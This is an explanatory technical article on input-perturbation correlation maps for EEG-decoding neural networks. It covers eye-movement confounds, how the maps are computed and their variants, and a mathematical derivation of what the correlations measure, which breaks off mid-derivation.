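# Input-perturbation correlation maps and what they show about a network and its data

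## Brain recordings, decoding networks and feature attribution

An input-perturbation correlation map shows which input features a trained neural network responds to. To make one, a researcher adds random noise to the input features, usually the strengths of the frequencies in a signal, and correlates the noise with the change in the network's output. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for networks that decode electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity at electrodes on the scalp.

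Researchers typically record EEG while people move their left or right hand, then train a network to predict from the recording which hand moved. Predicting what a person did or saw from their brain activity is called decoding. The network gets most of the trials right, but the researchers don't specify which part of the signal it should use, and they can't determine which part it uses by reading its weights. It may use activity from the brain areas that control the hands, but it may also use signals from the eyes. Blinks and glances produce voltages that reach the scalp, and if people tend to look towards the hand they are about to move, those voltages indicate which hand it is. Robin Schirrmeister raises this possibility in a thesis chapter, *Perturbation Visualization*, and there is some evidence that it happens.

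Kapitonova and Ball (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models*, re-examined BCI Competition IV 2a, one of the most widely used EEG datasets. Participants imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue when shown an arrow pointing left, right, down or up, respectively. Traces from electrodes near the eyes suggest that people blinked and glanced towards the tip of the arrow. Reported accuracies on this dataset have climbed from about 68% for the method that won the original competition to nearly 98%, and Kapitonova and Ball wanted to know how much of that comes from signals outside the brain. They found that the eye signal is available for a network to use, but did not measure how much it contributes to accuracy.

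Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, re-examined a study in which participants wrote the characters of "HELLO, WORLD!" in fixed boxes on a tablet while looking at it. The original study reported 94% accuracy in telling ten characters apart. Ravishankar and colleagues reached 85.6% with a single component of the EEG signal, which tracks horizontal eye movement. They also trained a decoder with examples of the letter L only from "HELLO" and tested it on the L in "WORLD". It did no better than chance, although the hand makes the same movement in both words. Most of the apparent handwriting decoding therefore relied on where on the tablet participants were looking.

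### What an electrode picks up

An EEG recording is a set of voltages over time, one series per electrode. Its oscillations reflect the synchronous activity of many thousands of neurons with the same orientation (van Wijk, Beek and Daffertshofer, 2012, *Neural synchrony within the motor system*). Electrode names combine a letter for the region with a number, odd on the left of the head and even on the right. The electrodes that matter throughout are C3, over the left motor cortex, and C4, over the right. Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so a right-hand movement should show up mainly at C3.

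"Mainly" is the right word, because an electrode does not record only the patch of brain beneath it. Current from any source spreads through the tissue and skull and reaches much of the scalp, an effect called volume conduction. According to *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data*, a tutorial review, electrodes quite far from a source can still measure it. If **s**(t) lists the activity of all the sources at time t and **x**(t) lists the voltages at the electrodes, then

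**x**(t) = M **s**(t),

where the matrix M holds the weight with which each source reaches each electrode. Brunner, Billinger and colleagues (2016), in *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, computed such weights from a realistic model of the head. A source directly under C4 had a weight of 19.70 at C4, 7.84 at F4 (further forward on the same side) and 1.51 at C3, across the head. They had chosen a favourable case, with sources that point straight up at the electrodes. Many real sources lie at other angles and project most strongly to some more distant spot.

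The same mixing applies to the eyes and to every other source of voltage, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. As a result, the readings at different electrodes rise and fall together. Two standard measures describe how far any two quantities do so:

- Covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their own means.
- Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which removes the units and leaves a number between −1 and 1.

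### Frequencies, amplitudes and phases

Much of what researchers know about movement and EEG concerns rhythms, so they usually describe the signal by its frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites a stretch of signal as a sum of regular oscillations:

x(t) = Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πfₖt + φₖ).

Each frequency fₖ has an amplitude Aₖ, the size of the oscillation, and a phase φₖ, the point in its cycle where the oscillation starts. Delaying a pure 10 Hz wave by a quarter of a cycle changes its phase but not its amplitude. For two seconds of signal sampled 250 times a second, the frequencies run from 0 to 125 Hz in steps of 0.5 Hz. The inverse transform rebuilds the original signal exactly. A researcher can therefore change some amplitudes, keep every phase, and turn the result back into a signal that a network can take as input. Many papers report power instead of amplitude; power is proportional to the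 amplitude squared.

Researchers group frequencies into bands. Schirrmeister and colleagues use alpha for 7–13 Hz, beta for 13–31 Hz and high gamma for 71–91 Hz. The borders are conventions that vary slightly between papers. The alpha-range rhythm over the motor cortex is often called mu.

Hand movement has well-documented effects on these bands. In the review by van Wijk and colleagues, alpha and beta amplitudes over the motor cortex fall before and during a movement, then rebound above their resting level once it ends. The fall in beta starts about two seconds before the movement, on the side of the brain opposite the active hand, and spreads to both sides while the hand moves. Gamma rises in short bursts around the start of the movement, and only on the side opposite the active hand.

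Newer recordings are consistent with this. In *Differential Beta and Gamma Activity Modulation during Unimanual and Bimanual Motor Learning*, Wu, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) recorded 43 people with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and analysed data from 41. While participants squeezed hand grips to steer a cursor, beta activity fell over the sensorimotor cortex on both sides for about a second and a half, and activity at 60–90 Hz rose. *Analysis of EEG signal by flicker-noise spectroscopy* reports a similar result for imagined movements. When people imagine moving their right hand, the alpha-range rhythm weakens at electrodes C3 and C4, but more at C3.

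Alpha drops on both sides for either hand, so it separates left from right by how much it drops on each side. High gamma is more one-sided but harder to record. Most knowledge of it comes from electrodes inside the skull, where the signal is much clearer. Smith, Weaver and colleagues (2014) note in *Non-invasive detection of high gamma band activity during motor imagery* that scalp EEG can detect high gamma, but that it was unclear how accurately EEG can locate it on the head.

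Eye movements overlap in frequency with brain signals. *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity*, a guide to removing eye signals, puts their range at 3–15 Hz, which includes the whole alpha band. Most of their power is at the low end, so Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated their decoding experiments after filtering out everything below 4 Hz. This makes it less likely that a network decodes eye movements, but it doesn't rule it out. When Kapitonova and Ball applied a 4 Hz filter to the competition data, the sharp onset of the presumed blink and glance was still visible. Ravishankar and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the design of the experiment, and that once a recording contains a signal that gives away the class, classifiers will almost always find what is left of it after cleaning.

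### From raw signal to class scores

In older decoding methods, a person chooses the features. The standard method for decoding movement, filter bank common spatial patterns, splits the signal into frequency bands and finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose power differs between the classes. A simple classifier then receives only these power values, so its decisions can depend only on band power.

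A convolutional network can start from the raw signal and learn its own features. In the 2017 study the input is a grid with one row per electrode and one column per time step. The deep network in that study processes it as follows:

1. Short filters, each ten samples long, slide along the time axis. A filter gives a large output wherever the signal resembles the filter's own shape.
2. A second set of filters combines the results across all electrodes. With a positive weight on C3 and a negative one on C4, for example, such a filter computes a difference between the two sides of the head.
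3. A nonlinear function bends the result, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small window of time.
4. Three more blocks of filtering and pooling build longer and more complex patterns out of these outputs.
5. A final layer produces one number per class, the class score.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If fₖ is the score for class k, its probability is

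pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σₘ exp(fₘ).

Training adjusts all the weights together so that the correct class gets a high probability.

The perturbation map uses the scores from before the softmax, which show whether the evidence for one class grew or the evidence for the others shrank. The probability alone can't distinguish these cases. For example, if four classes have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the leading class has a probability of about 0.71. That probability rises to 0.87 if the leading score increases to 3, but also if it stays at 2 and the other three fall to −1.

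In 2017, learning features from raw data improved accuracy only slightly. Schirrmeister and colleagues report an average of 84.0% for the deep network and 82.1% for filter bank common spatial patterns. Learning from raw data was appealing because a network might find features nobody had thought to build in, but someone then has to work out what those features are. None of the five steps above computes the amplitude of a band, so it is an open question for each trained network whether it has learned to do so.

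Networks of this kind are still in use. Ravishankar and colleagues tested EEGNet, a small convolutional network, on a new dataset of four handwritten letters, designed to prevent eye movements from revealing the letter. EEGNet reached 41.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The best of three much larger models, pretrained on big collections of EEG, reached 32.2%.

### Feature attribution and two different questions

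Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its part in a model's output. A feature can be a pixel, a voltage at one electrode and moment, or the amplitude of one frequency at one electrode. EEG researchers often draw the scores on an outline of the head, which makes them look much like a map of brain activity.

Ravishankar and colleagues used one such method, Grad-CAM, which relies on the gradients of a class score, meaning how fast the score changes as values inside the network change. They applied it to an EEGNet that decoded imagined letters, feeding it the average of 120 trials of the letter L from one participant. The highlighted region lay near the midline, roughly over the left half of the brain, where activity for an imagined right-hand movement should be. They had also averaged that participant's recordings at an electrode in the same area, without any network,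 and found the slow negative shift in voltage that normally accompanies movement.

These two analyses are easy to run together because they point to the same part of the head, but they answer different questions.

The question "Which features change this network's output?" is about one trained model. A researcher needs only the model and some inputs to run through it to find the answer. A second network trained on the same recordings could do the task another way, so the answer could be different for that network.

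**Which features differ between the classes in the data?** This can be answered from the recordings and their labels, without a network. Schirrmeister and colleagues did so for their own data by correlating the strength of each frequency band at each electrode with the class of the trial. As the physiology predicts, alpha fell on both sides of the head, more strongly opposite the moving hand, and high gamma rose.

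A difference between the classes in the data need not come from the brain. In the "HELLO, WORLD!" recordings, the eye signal differs very clearly between characters, so it would be a correct answer to the question of which features differ between classes. Deciding whether a feature comes from the motor cortex or the eyes requires knowing how each produces voltages on the scalp.

The features an accurate network responds to are not necessarily the ones in the data that carry information about the target, the quantity to be predicted. In *Perturbation Visualization*, Schirrmeister advises against inferring one directly from the other, partly because of suppressor variables, features unrelated to the target that still improve the prediction.

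## How the map is computed

After training, with the network's weights fixed, Schirrmeister and colleagues add noise to the amplitudes of all frequencies at all electrodes at once. They then use the correlation to work out which of those changes affected the output.

### The 2017 algorithm

Let i number the trials, c the electrodes, f the frequencies and k the classes. The signal of trial i at electrode c has amplitude A(i,c,f) and phase φ(i,c,f) at frequency f. The network gives the trial a score yₖ(i) for class k, before the softmax. The computation takes six steps, which *Perturbation Visualization* lists in nearly this form:

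1. Apply the Fourier transform to every training trial to get its amplitudes and phases.
2. Draw a random number ε(i,c,f) for every trial, electrode and frequency from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Add it to the amplitude, so that A′ = A + ε, and leave the phase alone.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to A′ and φ.
4. Run the original and the perturbed trial through the network and subtract the scores: Δₖ(i) = yₖ′(i) − yₖ(i).
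5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, 400 times in all.
6. For each electrode, frequency and class, correlate the noise with the change in the score: r(c,f,k) = corr(ε(·,c,f), Δₖ(·)).

In pseudocode:

```
y_old  = scores(X)                      # before the softmax
A, phi = fourier(X)                     # trials x electrodes x frequencies
for p in 1..400:
    eps[p]   = gaussian(mean=0, variance=1, shape of A)
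    X_new    = inverse_fourier(A + eps[p], phi)
    delta[p] = scores(X_new) - y_old    # trials x classes
for each electrode c, frequency f, class k:
    r[c,f,k] = corr(eps[:,:,c,f], delta[:,:,k])
```

As an example of step 6, suppose that in three runs the noise on the 10 Hz amplitude at C3 is +1.2, −0.4 and −0.8, and the right-hand score changes by −0.30, +0.05 and +0.25. The score moves in the opposite direction to the amplitude in each run, and the correlation is −0.98.

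Real values are much closer to zero. A two-second signal sampled at 250 Hz has 251 frequencies, so with 128 electrodes each perturbed trial contains about 32,000 altered amplitudes, all of which can affect the same score. This is why the procedure needs so many repetitions. Even if a feature has no effect, its correlation is roughly ±1/√n by chance, where n is the number of pairs of noise and score change. The larger dataset in the 2017 study has about 880 training trials per person. The chance level would be about 0.034 with one perturbation per trial, and 400 perturbations reduce it to about 0.002 if all the pairs enter one correlation.

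Schirrmeister and colleagues also confirmed that the network classified the perturbed trials almost as accurately as the originals.

### From correlations to a scalp map

There is now one correlation for each electrode, frequency and class, which is too many to look at. For each class, the researcher averages each electrode's correlations over the frequencies in a band, such as the 13 half-hertz steps in alpha (7–13 Hz). The researcher then draws each electrode's average as a colour at its place on an outline of the head. This produces one map for each class and band.

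The sign gives the direction of the effect:

- A positive value means that the class score tended to rise when the noise raised the amplitude at that electrode, and to fall when the noise lowered it.
- A negative value means that the score tended to fall when the amplitude rose, and to rise when it fell.

The example map in the 2017 paper is for the alpha band and the right-hand class. Its values are negative over the left motor cortex, so less alpha there raises the right-hand score. The values are positive over the right motor cortex, so less alpha there lowers the score. The map does not show how alpha changes when people move their right hand.

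The algorithm perturbs all the training trials, whatever their class, and records all the class scores for each of them. The map for the right-hand class therefore reflects how perturbations change the right-hand score in every trial, including those where the person in the recording is moving the left hand or resting.

Averaging over a band can also hide effects. If a network responds positively to 8 Hz and negatively to 12 Hz at the same electrode, the two correlations cancel and the electrode looks unimportant. The full set of correlations, before averaging, would show both effects.

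Colours can also mislead when each map has its own scale, because a weak effect in one frequency range looks as vivid as a strong effect in another. Völker, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG*, scaled the colours separately for each frequency range but plotted the largest correlation above each map, so readers can compare the maps.

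### How the tutorial code pools the trials

The written algorithm leaves some choices open, such as whether to put all 400 perturbations into one correlation or to compute one correlation per perturbation. Braindecode's *Amplitude Perturbation Visualization*, a tutorial for the open-source toolbox that grew out of the 2017 work, shows one way of settling them. It trains a single network on recordings from 50 people who imagined moving their left or right hand, with 64 electrodes. It then does the following:

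- It cuts the trials into inputs of 450 samples and joins the inputs from all trials and all 50 people into one array. From then on, the code no longer uses the information about which person or trial an input came from.
- The network makes several predictions as it slides along each input. The code takes the scores before the softmax and averages them over time, which leaves one score per class and input.
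- It draws new noise for the whole array 12 times. The log records a separate correlation step in each of the 12 rounds.
- The final array has 64 × 226 × 2 entries, for electrodes, frequencies and classes. It has no dimension for the rounds, so the code evidently combines the 12 sets of correlations into one, presumably by averaging.

Averaging 12 correlations should give nearly the same result as one correlation over all the pairs, because every round has the same inputs and the same kind of noise. The choice to pool people matters more. The 2017 study used a separate network for each person and averaged the individual maps to get the group map. The tutorial uses one network for everyone, so its map can't show whether the network responds differently to different people's signals.

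For the scalp map, the tutorial averages over 7–14 Hz, a slightly wider range than the paper's alpha band. It uses one colour scale for both classes, symmetric around zero, so equally strong colours represent equally strong correlations.

### The companion method, which uses no noise

The 2017 paper has a second kind of map, the input-feature unit-output correlation map. It takes advantage of the fact that band power varies anyway, from moment to moment and from trial to trial. A unit is one of the many numbers that a network computes on the way to its scores, and the unit's receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect it. The steps for one band and one layer are:

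1. Filter the signal to the band and compute its envelope, a curve that follows the size of the oscillation over time.
2. Square the envelope and average it over a sliding window as long as the receptive field of the units in that layer.
3. Run the original, unperturbed signals through the network and record the units' outputs.
4. Join all trials end to end, and correlate the averaged envelope at each electrode with the outputs of each filter.

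Different filters can represent the same band power with opposite signs, so Schirrmeister and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over the filters. They then compute the same map for an untrained network and subtract it, because even random weights give some correlation with band power. The finished map shows how much more closely a layer's outputs follow the power of a band after training than before. Because the absolute values remove the signs, it doesn't show whether the outputs rise or fall as the power increases.

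However, a unit's output can correlate with band power even if the unit doesn't use it. Suppose a network uses only eye movements to decode which hand is moving. On right-hand trials, the units that respond to the right-hand class have high outputs, and alpha at C3, over the left motor cortex, is low because the person is moving the right hand. The companion map would show a correlation between alpha at C3 and these units, even though removing alpha from the recording wouldn't change the network's answers.

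To help judge how serious this problem is, Schirrmeister and colleagues also correlated the units' outputs with the class labels. This shows how strongly each layer encodes the class, and a layer that encodes the class will correlate with everything else that differs between classes. But these correlations can't separate a cause of the output from something that merely goes along with it, so they added the perturbation map.

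Random noise separates the two. The noise at C3 comes from a random number generator, so it has no systematic relation to the class, the eyes or the noise at any other electrode. If the score correlates with the noise over many repetitions, the change in the signal at C3 must have caused the change in the score. In the eye-movement example, alpha noise at C3 would not change the score, so the correlation would stay at chance level.

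The companion map still has advantages. All its inputs are real recordings, and it shows in which layer information about a band appears, whereas the 2017 perturbation map covers only the final scores.

### Multiplicative noise and intermediate layers

Some later work uses the original method unchanged. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation Neural Network for Motor Imagery EEG Decoding*, for example, applies it to a different kind of network, with the same Gaussian noise and three bands. Other papers change what they perturb or what they measure.

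In *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017) studied how a network builds up its features from layer to layer. They used the deep network from the 2017 study, trained separately for 14 people, and measured how the noise affected four of its convolutional layers instead of the class scores. They left out the first layer because no nonlinear function separates it from the next one, which makes its filters hard to interpret individually.

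Hartmann and colleagues also multiply each amplitude by a random factor close to 1 instead of adding a random number. EEG amplitudes are generally much larger at low frequencies than at high ones, so additive noise of a fixed size may barely change a 5 Hz amplitude but greatly change an 80 Hz one. Multiplying keeps the relative change similar across frequencies. The factor is drawn from N(1, 0.02). If 0.02 is the standard deviation, a typical amplitude changes by about 2%. If it is the variance, as the second number in this notation often is, the typical change is about 14%.

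A filter inside the network has one output for each position in time. To reduce these to a single number, Hartmann and colleagues average the difference between the original and perturbed outputs over all positions. If the filter measures the amplitude of a frequency, raising that amplitude should shift all its outputs in the same direction, and the average shows the shift. If the filter follows the individual ups and downs of the wave, a larger wave raises some outputs and lowers others, so the differences mostly cancel. The average therefore picks out filters that respond to amplitude regardless of phase.

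They subtract the perturbed output from the original one, the reverse of step 4 above, which flips the sign of every correlation. This doesn't affect their results, because they take absolute values and then average over filters, electrodes, people and repetitions. This leaves one number per layer and frequency, which makes layers easy to compare but doesn't show where on the head the effect is or whether the correlation is positive or negative.

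### Phase shifts

The amplitude method keeps every phase fixed, so it can't show whether a network uses phase. Hartmann and Schirrmeister developed a version that keeps the amplitudes fixed and shifts the phase of each frequency by a random angle drawn from the distribution N(0, π).

Every electrode gets the same phase shift at a given frequency. Separate shifts would also change how closely the electrodes oscillate in step with one another, and a network might react to that instead of to the phase itself. Because the shift is shared, the phase version can't show which electrodes matter.

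To measure the effect of a phase shift, Hartmann and colleagues correlate a filter's outputs over time before the shift with its outputs after it. The averaged difference from the amplitude method would not work here, because a phase shift changes when a phase-sensitive filter gives its high outputs but hardly changes their average. A correlation near 1 means that the shift made little difference. In a simplified example in *Perturbation Visualization*, the correlation is 0.97 for a phase-insensitive filter and −0.94 for a phase-sensitive one.

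The last step correlates these similarity values with the phase shifts, in the same way as for amplitudes. The formula in the paper uses the shift including its direction, which should give a linear correlation close to zero, because a shift forward by a given angle lowers the similarity as much as a shift backward by the same angle. The calculation works if it uses only the size of the shift, which is presumably what the code does.

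### Noise on the voltage

When a person notices a mistake, the voltage at some electrodes rises or falls after a fairly fixed delay. To map non-rhythmic responses like this one, the researcher skips the Fourier transform and adds Gaussian noise directly to the voltage at each electrode and time step. The rest of the procedure stays the same. It gives one correlation per electrode, time step and class, which the researcher draws as a series of scalp maps over time. A positive value means a higher voltage at that electrode and time step raised the class score.

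Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*, used this version for networks that predict, from the EEG of a person watching a video, whether a robot succeeds or fails at a task. They also computed amplitude maps, with 30 rounds of noise, but concentrated on the voltage maps because of how older decoding methods performed on the same recordings. When the robot grasped a ball, filter bank common spatial patterns, which can use only band power, reached 52.4% and 53.1% accuracy in two time windows, close to the 50% chance level. A linear classifier that works on the voltages reached 58.1% and 58.5%, which suggests that the useful information was mostly in the voltages. The argument is weaker for their other task, in which a robot poured a drink, because the linear classifier was ahead in one time window (67.5% against 60.1%) and behind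 in the other (63.0% against 66.5%).

A year later, the group made the same choice in *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals* (Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2018), for networks that classify which of two robots a person is watching. Each map covers 0.2 seconds and is an average over participants and 30 rounds of noise. The maps for the two classes have opposite signs, which the paper describes as expected. With only two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training tends to push them in opposite directions. The second map therefore adds little to the first.

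A voltage map can miss a rhythm that the network relies on. Suppose a network uses only the amplitude of a 10 Hz rhythm at one electrode, and the rhythm's phase varies from trial to trial. Raising the voltage at one moment makes the wave larger if it is at a peak and smaller if it is in a trough. Over many trials these effects cancel, so the voltage map is blank at that electrode even though the network depends heavily on it. Voltage maps therefore suit tasks in which the response comes at the same time in every trial, as with a video that always starts at the same point. An amplitude map doesn't need this alignment, but each of its perturbations changes an oscillation over the whole stretch of signal, so it can't show when within that stretch the oscillation matters.

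It can make sense to compute both voltage and amplitude maps, as Völker and colleagues did for networks that detect when a person has made a mistake. In one of their tasks, 31 people had to press a button with the left or right hand, depending on the middle letter of a row of five. The voltage maps follow the response over time, and the amplitude maps cover a single window from 50 to 750 milliseconds after the error.

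### Gradients instead of noise

Klaus-Robert Müller, a machine-learning researcher, suggested to Schirrmeister and colleagues that they could do without the noise. The inverse Fourier transform is differentiable, so one can calculate exactly how the signal changes with each amplitude. The network is also differentiable, so a researcher can chain the two together and compute the gradient of a class score with respect to every amplitude directly.

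A small increase in the amplitude A at one frequency adds a little of the wave cos(2πft + φ) to the signal. The chain rule then gives, for electrode c,

∂yₖ/∂A(c,f) = Σₜ [∂yₖ/∂x_c(t)] · cos(2πft + φ(c,f)).

The term in square brackets measures how strongly the score reacts to the voltage at each moment. The sum is large when this reaction rises and falls in step with the oscillation already in the trial. The phase stays fixed, as in the noise version.

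*Perturbation Visualization* explains that computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, while the original method needs hundreds of forward passes. Each class score needs its own gradient, so four classes take somewhat more computation, but still far less than the original method. The result also has different units. A gradient is the change in score per unit of amplitude and can be any size, while a correlation always lies between −1 and 1.

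The two versions agree best when the network is close to linear around the original trial, so that doubling a small change in amplitude doubles the change in the score. They can disagree badly when the score has fine ripples on top of a broader trend. For example, if the score depends on one amplitude as y = 0.1A + 0.05 sin(40A), it rises with A at a rate of about 0.1 over any sizeable range, but the gradient at a single point can be anywhere between −1.9 and 2.1, depending on where on a ripple the trial lies. Noise with a variance of 1 spans many ripples and averages them out, so the correlation is about 0.94 if no other amplitude affects the score.

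## What the correlation measures about the network

Each value in the perturbation map estimates how steeply a class score rises or falls with one amplitude, averaged over the noise and the training trials and divided by a number that is the same for every amplitude. *Perturbation Visualization* explains how to compute the map but gives no formula for what the correlation converges to, so the formulas below are an independent derivation. They use a standard theorem that other authors have used to prove the same result for closely related methods.

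Let a₁, …, a_d be the amplitudes of one trial, with one amplitude for each frequency at each electrode, and let y(a) be the score of one class. The noise values ε₁, …, ε_d are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ² (σ = 1 in the 2017 algorithm). The noise changes the score by Δ = y(a + ε) − y(a).

### Linear networks

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the amplitudes, y(a) = w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d. Then

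Δ = w₁ε₁ + … + w_d ε_d,

which is the same for every trial. Because the noise values are independent, only the term wⱼεⱼ varies together with εⱼ, so the covariance of εⱼ and Δ is σ²wⱼ. The standard deviation of Δ is σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of w₁² + … + w_d². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

rⱼ = σ²wⱼ / (σ · σ‖w‖) = wⱼ / ‖w‖.

If two amplitudes have weights of 3 and −4, the correlations are 0.6 and −0.8. These values don't depend on the size of the noise, and their squares add up to 1.

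This fixed total makes each correlation depend on what else the researcher perturbs. Suppose the score also depends on 100 other amplitudes, each with a weight of 1. If the researcher adds noise only to the first two, their correlations are still 0.6 and −0.8. Adding noise to all 102 increases ‖w‖ from 5 to about 11.2, and the same two correlations shrink to 0.27 and −0.36, even though the network hasn't changed. The absolute strengths of correlations therefore can't be compared between maps made with different numbers of electrodes or frequencies.

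The overall strength of a map doesn't show how much the score depends on the amplitudes, because multiplying every weight by 100 doesn't change the map. Even an untrained linear network with tiny random weights has squared correlations that add up to 1. Training changes which features have large correlations.

### The size of the correlations and their sampling error

If 25,000 features have equal weights, each correlation is 1/√25,000, or about 0.006. Real maps have similar numbers of features. The network that Hartmann and colleagues studied takes 522 time points from 128 electrodes, which gives about 33,500 amplitudes, and the Braindecode tutorial has 14,464. Correlations are larger when a network relies on few features. If only 100 of the 25,000 matter, and they matter equally, each has a correlation of 0.1.

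The table compares an equally weighted feature's correlation of 0.006 with the chance level, which is about 1/√n for n pairs of noise and score change.

| Data in the correlation | n | Chance correlation | 0.006 as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, 400 perturbations | 400 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 220 trials of one class, 400 perturbations each | 88,000 | 0.0034 | 1.9 |
| 880 trials, 400 perturbations each | 352,000 | 0.0017 | 3.8 |

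With 400 perturbations, a noise-based map of a single trial is therefore useless unless the network relies on very few features. Pooling all trials makes the effect visible, but single entries remain unreliable because, among 25,000 features with no effect, four or five would reach a correlation of 0.006 by chance.

Averaging the correlations over the 13 frequency steps of the alpha band lowers the chance level from 0.0017 to 0.0017/√13, or about 0.0005, while an effect that has the same sign and size at all 13 frequencies keeps its full size. This makes a scalp map much more trustworthy than the individual correlations behind it.

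The benefit disappears if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, as Hartmann and colleagues do, because chance correlations then no longer cancel. If each repetition covers their roughly 800 training trials per person, a frequency with no effect still has an average absolute correlation of about 0.028, and further repetitions don't lower it. This baseline is the same for every layer and frequency, so it can't explain the differences between layers, but a small positive value in their curves is not evidence of an effect.

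### Nonlinear networks and Stein's lemma

For a nonlinear network, the slope of the score with respect to an amplitude varies from one input to the next. If the noise is Gaussian, the covariance picks out the average slope:

cov(εⱼ, y(a + ε)) = σ² · E[∂y/∂aⱼ at a + ε],

where E stands for the average over the noise. This is Stein's lemma. *SmoothHess* (2023), which uses the lemma to study how features interact in a network, gives the conditions: the function needs a derivative almost everywhere, and the average size of that derivative must be finite. The function must also have no jumps. Kinks are harmless, so the lemma covers the usual nonlinear functions and pooling steps.

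The proof for one feature takes two steps. The Gaussian density p(ε) has the slope p′(ε) = −ε p(ε)/σ², so ε p(ε) can be replaced by −σ² p′(ε). Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the density to the score:

∫ ε y(a + ε) p(ε) dε = −σ² ∫ y(a + ε) p′(ε) dε = σ² ∫ y′(a + ε) p(ε) dε.

The left side is the covariance, because the noise has mean 0. The right side is σ² times the average slope.

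This average can differ from the slope at the original trial. For y = a³ and a = 1, the slope at the trial is 3, but noise with variance 1 gives an average slope of 6, because the curve gets much steeper further from zero. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that the average slope equals the slope of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the original function averaged over the noise around that point. A textbook, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), describes the noise-based estimate as unbiased for the slope of the smoothed function and biased for the slope of the original one.

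The map pools many trials. The noise has mean 0 in each of them, so the pooled covariance is simply the average of the covariances within trials. Write gⱼ for the slope averaged over the noise and over all training trials. Then

rⱼ = σ gⱼ / sd(Δ),

where sd(Δ) is the standard deviation of the score change over all pairs. In the linear case gⱼ is wⱼ and sd(Δ) is σ‖w‖, which gives the earlier result.

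### Dividing by the standard deviation

Within the map for one class, every feature has the same sd(Δ), so a correlation twice as large means an average slope twice as large. This doesn't hold across classes, people or networks, because sd(Δ) can differ. Suppose two people's networks have the same average slope of −0.02 for alpha at C3, but the second network reacts more strongly to other frequencies, so its sd(Δ) is 4 instead of 2. The correlations are then −0.01 for the first network and −0.005 for the second. In a group average of such maps, a network whose score reacts strongly to the noise therefore contributes less for the same slope.

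The division also explains why the algorithm subtracts the original score. Without the subtraction, the covariance would be the same, since the noise is unrelated to the original scores. But the standard deviation would also include the differences in original score between trials, and in most cases every correlation would shrink.

sd(Δ) includes all the variation that the noise causes in the score, even variation that contributes nothing to the average slope. The ripples in the score y = 0.1A + 0.05 sin(40A) add to sd(Δ) but not to the average slope, which is why the correlation was 0.94 and not 1.

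For a nonlinear network, the squared correlations therefore add up to less than 1. Their sum is the share of the variance in Δ that the best single linear function of the noise can explain, and computing it requires only the correlations. A sum of 0.9 would mean that the map captures nearly all of the noise's effect on the score, while a sum of 0.1 would mean that it misses most of that effect. Chance inflates the sum by about d/n, which the researcher has to subtract. This correction is 0.07 for 25,000 features and 352,000 pairs, but it is more than 60 for one trial with 400 perturbations, which makes the sum meaningless in that case.

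### Effects that average to zero

A correlation of zero means that the average slope is zero. The network may still use the feature, and small functions show how.

Suppose a score is y = −(a − 5)², which is highest when the amplitude a is 5, and the trial has an amplitude of 5. Noise of +1 and noise of −1 both lower the score by 1, so the correlation between the noise and the score is zero even though the noise fully determines the score.

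Interactions can vanish in the same way. With y = (a₁ − 5)(a₂ − 5), the score is high if both amplitudes are above 5 or both are below 5. The slope with respect to a₁ is a₂ − 5, which is positive in some trials and negative in others. If a₂ averages 5, the pooled correlation for a₁ is zero. Likewise, the correlation for a₂ is zero if a₁ averages 5.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses a classification problem of this kind as a toy example. The label is the sign of the product of two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, each symmetric around zero. The paper is concerned with explanations of single trials, and the best classifier has a nonzero gradient in almost every trial. A pooled map would be blank even though this classifier makes no mistakes, because the gradients would cancel. For each trial with signals s₁ and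 s₂, there is an equally likely one with −s₁ and −s₂, where every slope has the opposite sign.

To find interactions, one can apply Stein's lemma a second time, to the slope instead of the score:

cov(εᵢ, ∂y/∂aⱼ) = σ² · E[∂²y/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ].

The right side contains the average of the second derivative, which measures how much one feature's effect depends on the other. *SmoothHess* builds on second-order results like this one to estimate interactions in trained networks. With 25,000 amplitudes there are about 312 million pairs of amplitudes, so an EEG researcher would have to pick a few features or bands in advance.

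Effects can also cancel between groups of trials. If more alpha at C3 lowers the right-hand score by 0.2 per unit in right-hand trials and raises it by 0.2 in an equal number of left-hand trials, the pooled map shows no effect at C3. Separate maps for the two groups would show both effects, but with a larger sampling error, about 0.0034 instead of 0.0017 if each of four classes has 220 trials.

Noise can also be too small to show an effect. Suppose a score depends on an amplitude a only when a exceeds 10, so that y = max(0, a − 10), and the amplitude in the recordings is around 3. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 practically never pushes the amplitude past the threshold. Splitting the trials or looking at pairs doesn't help, and the only remedy is a larger perturbation.

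### Additive and multiplicative noise

For the multiplicative noise of Hartmann and colleagues, write the random factor as 1 + ηⱼ, where ηⱼ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². A small increase in ηⱼ raises the amplitude by aⱼ times as much, so the slope of the score with respect to ηⱼ is aⱼ times its slope with respect to the amplitude. Stein's lemma then gives

cov(ηⱼ, Δ) = τ² · E[aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ],

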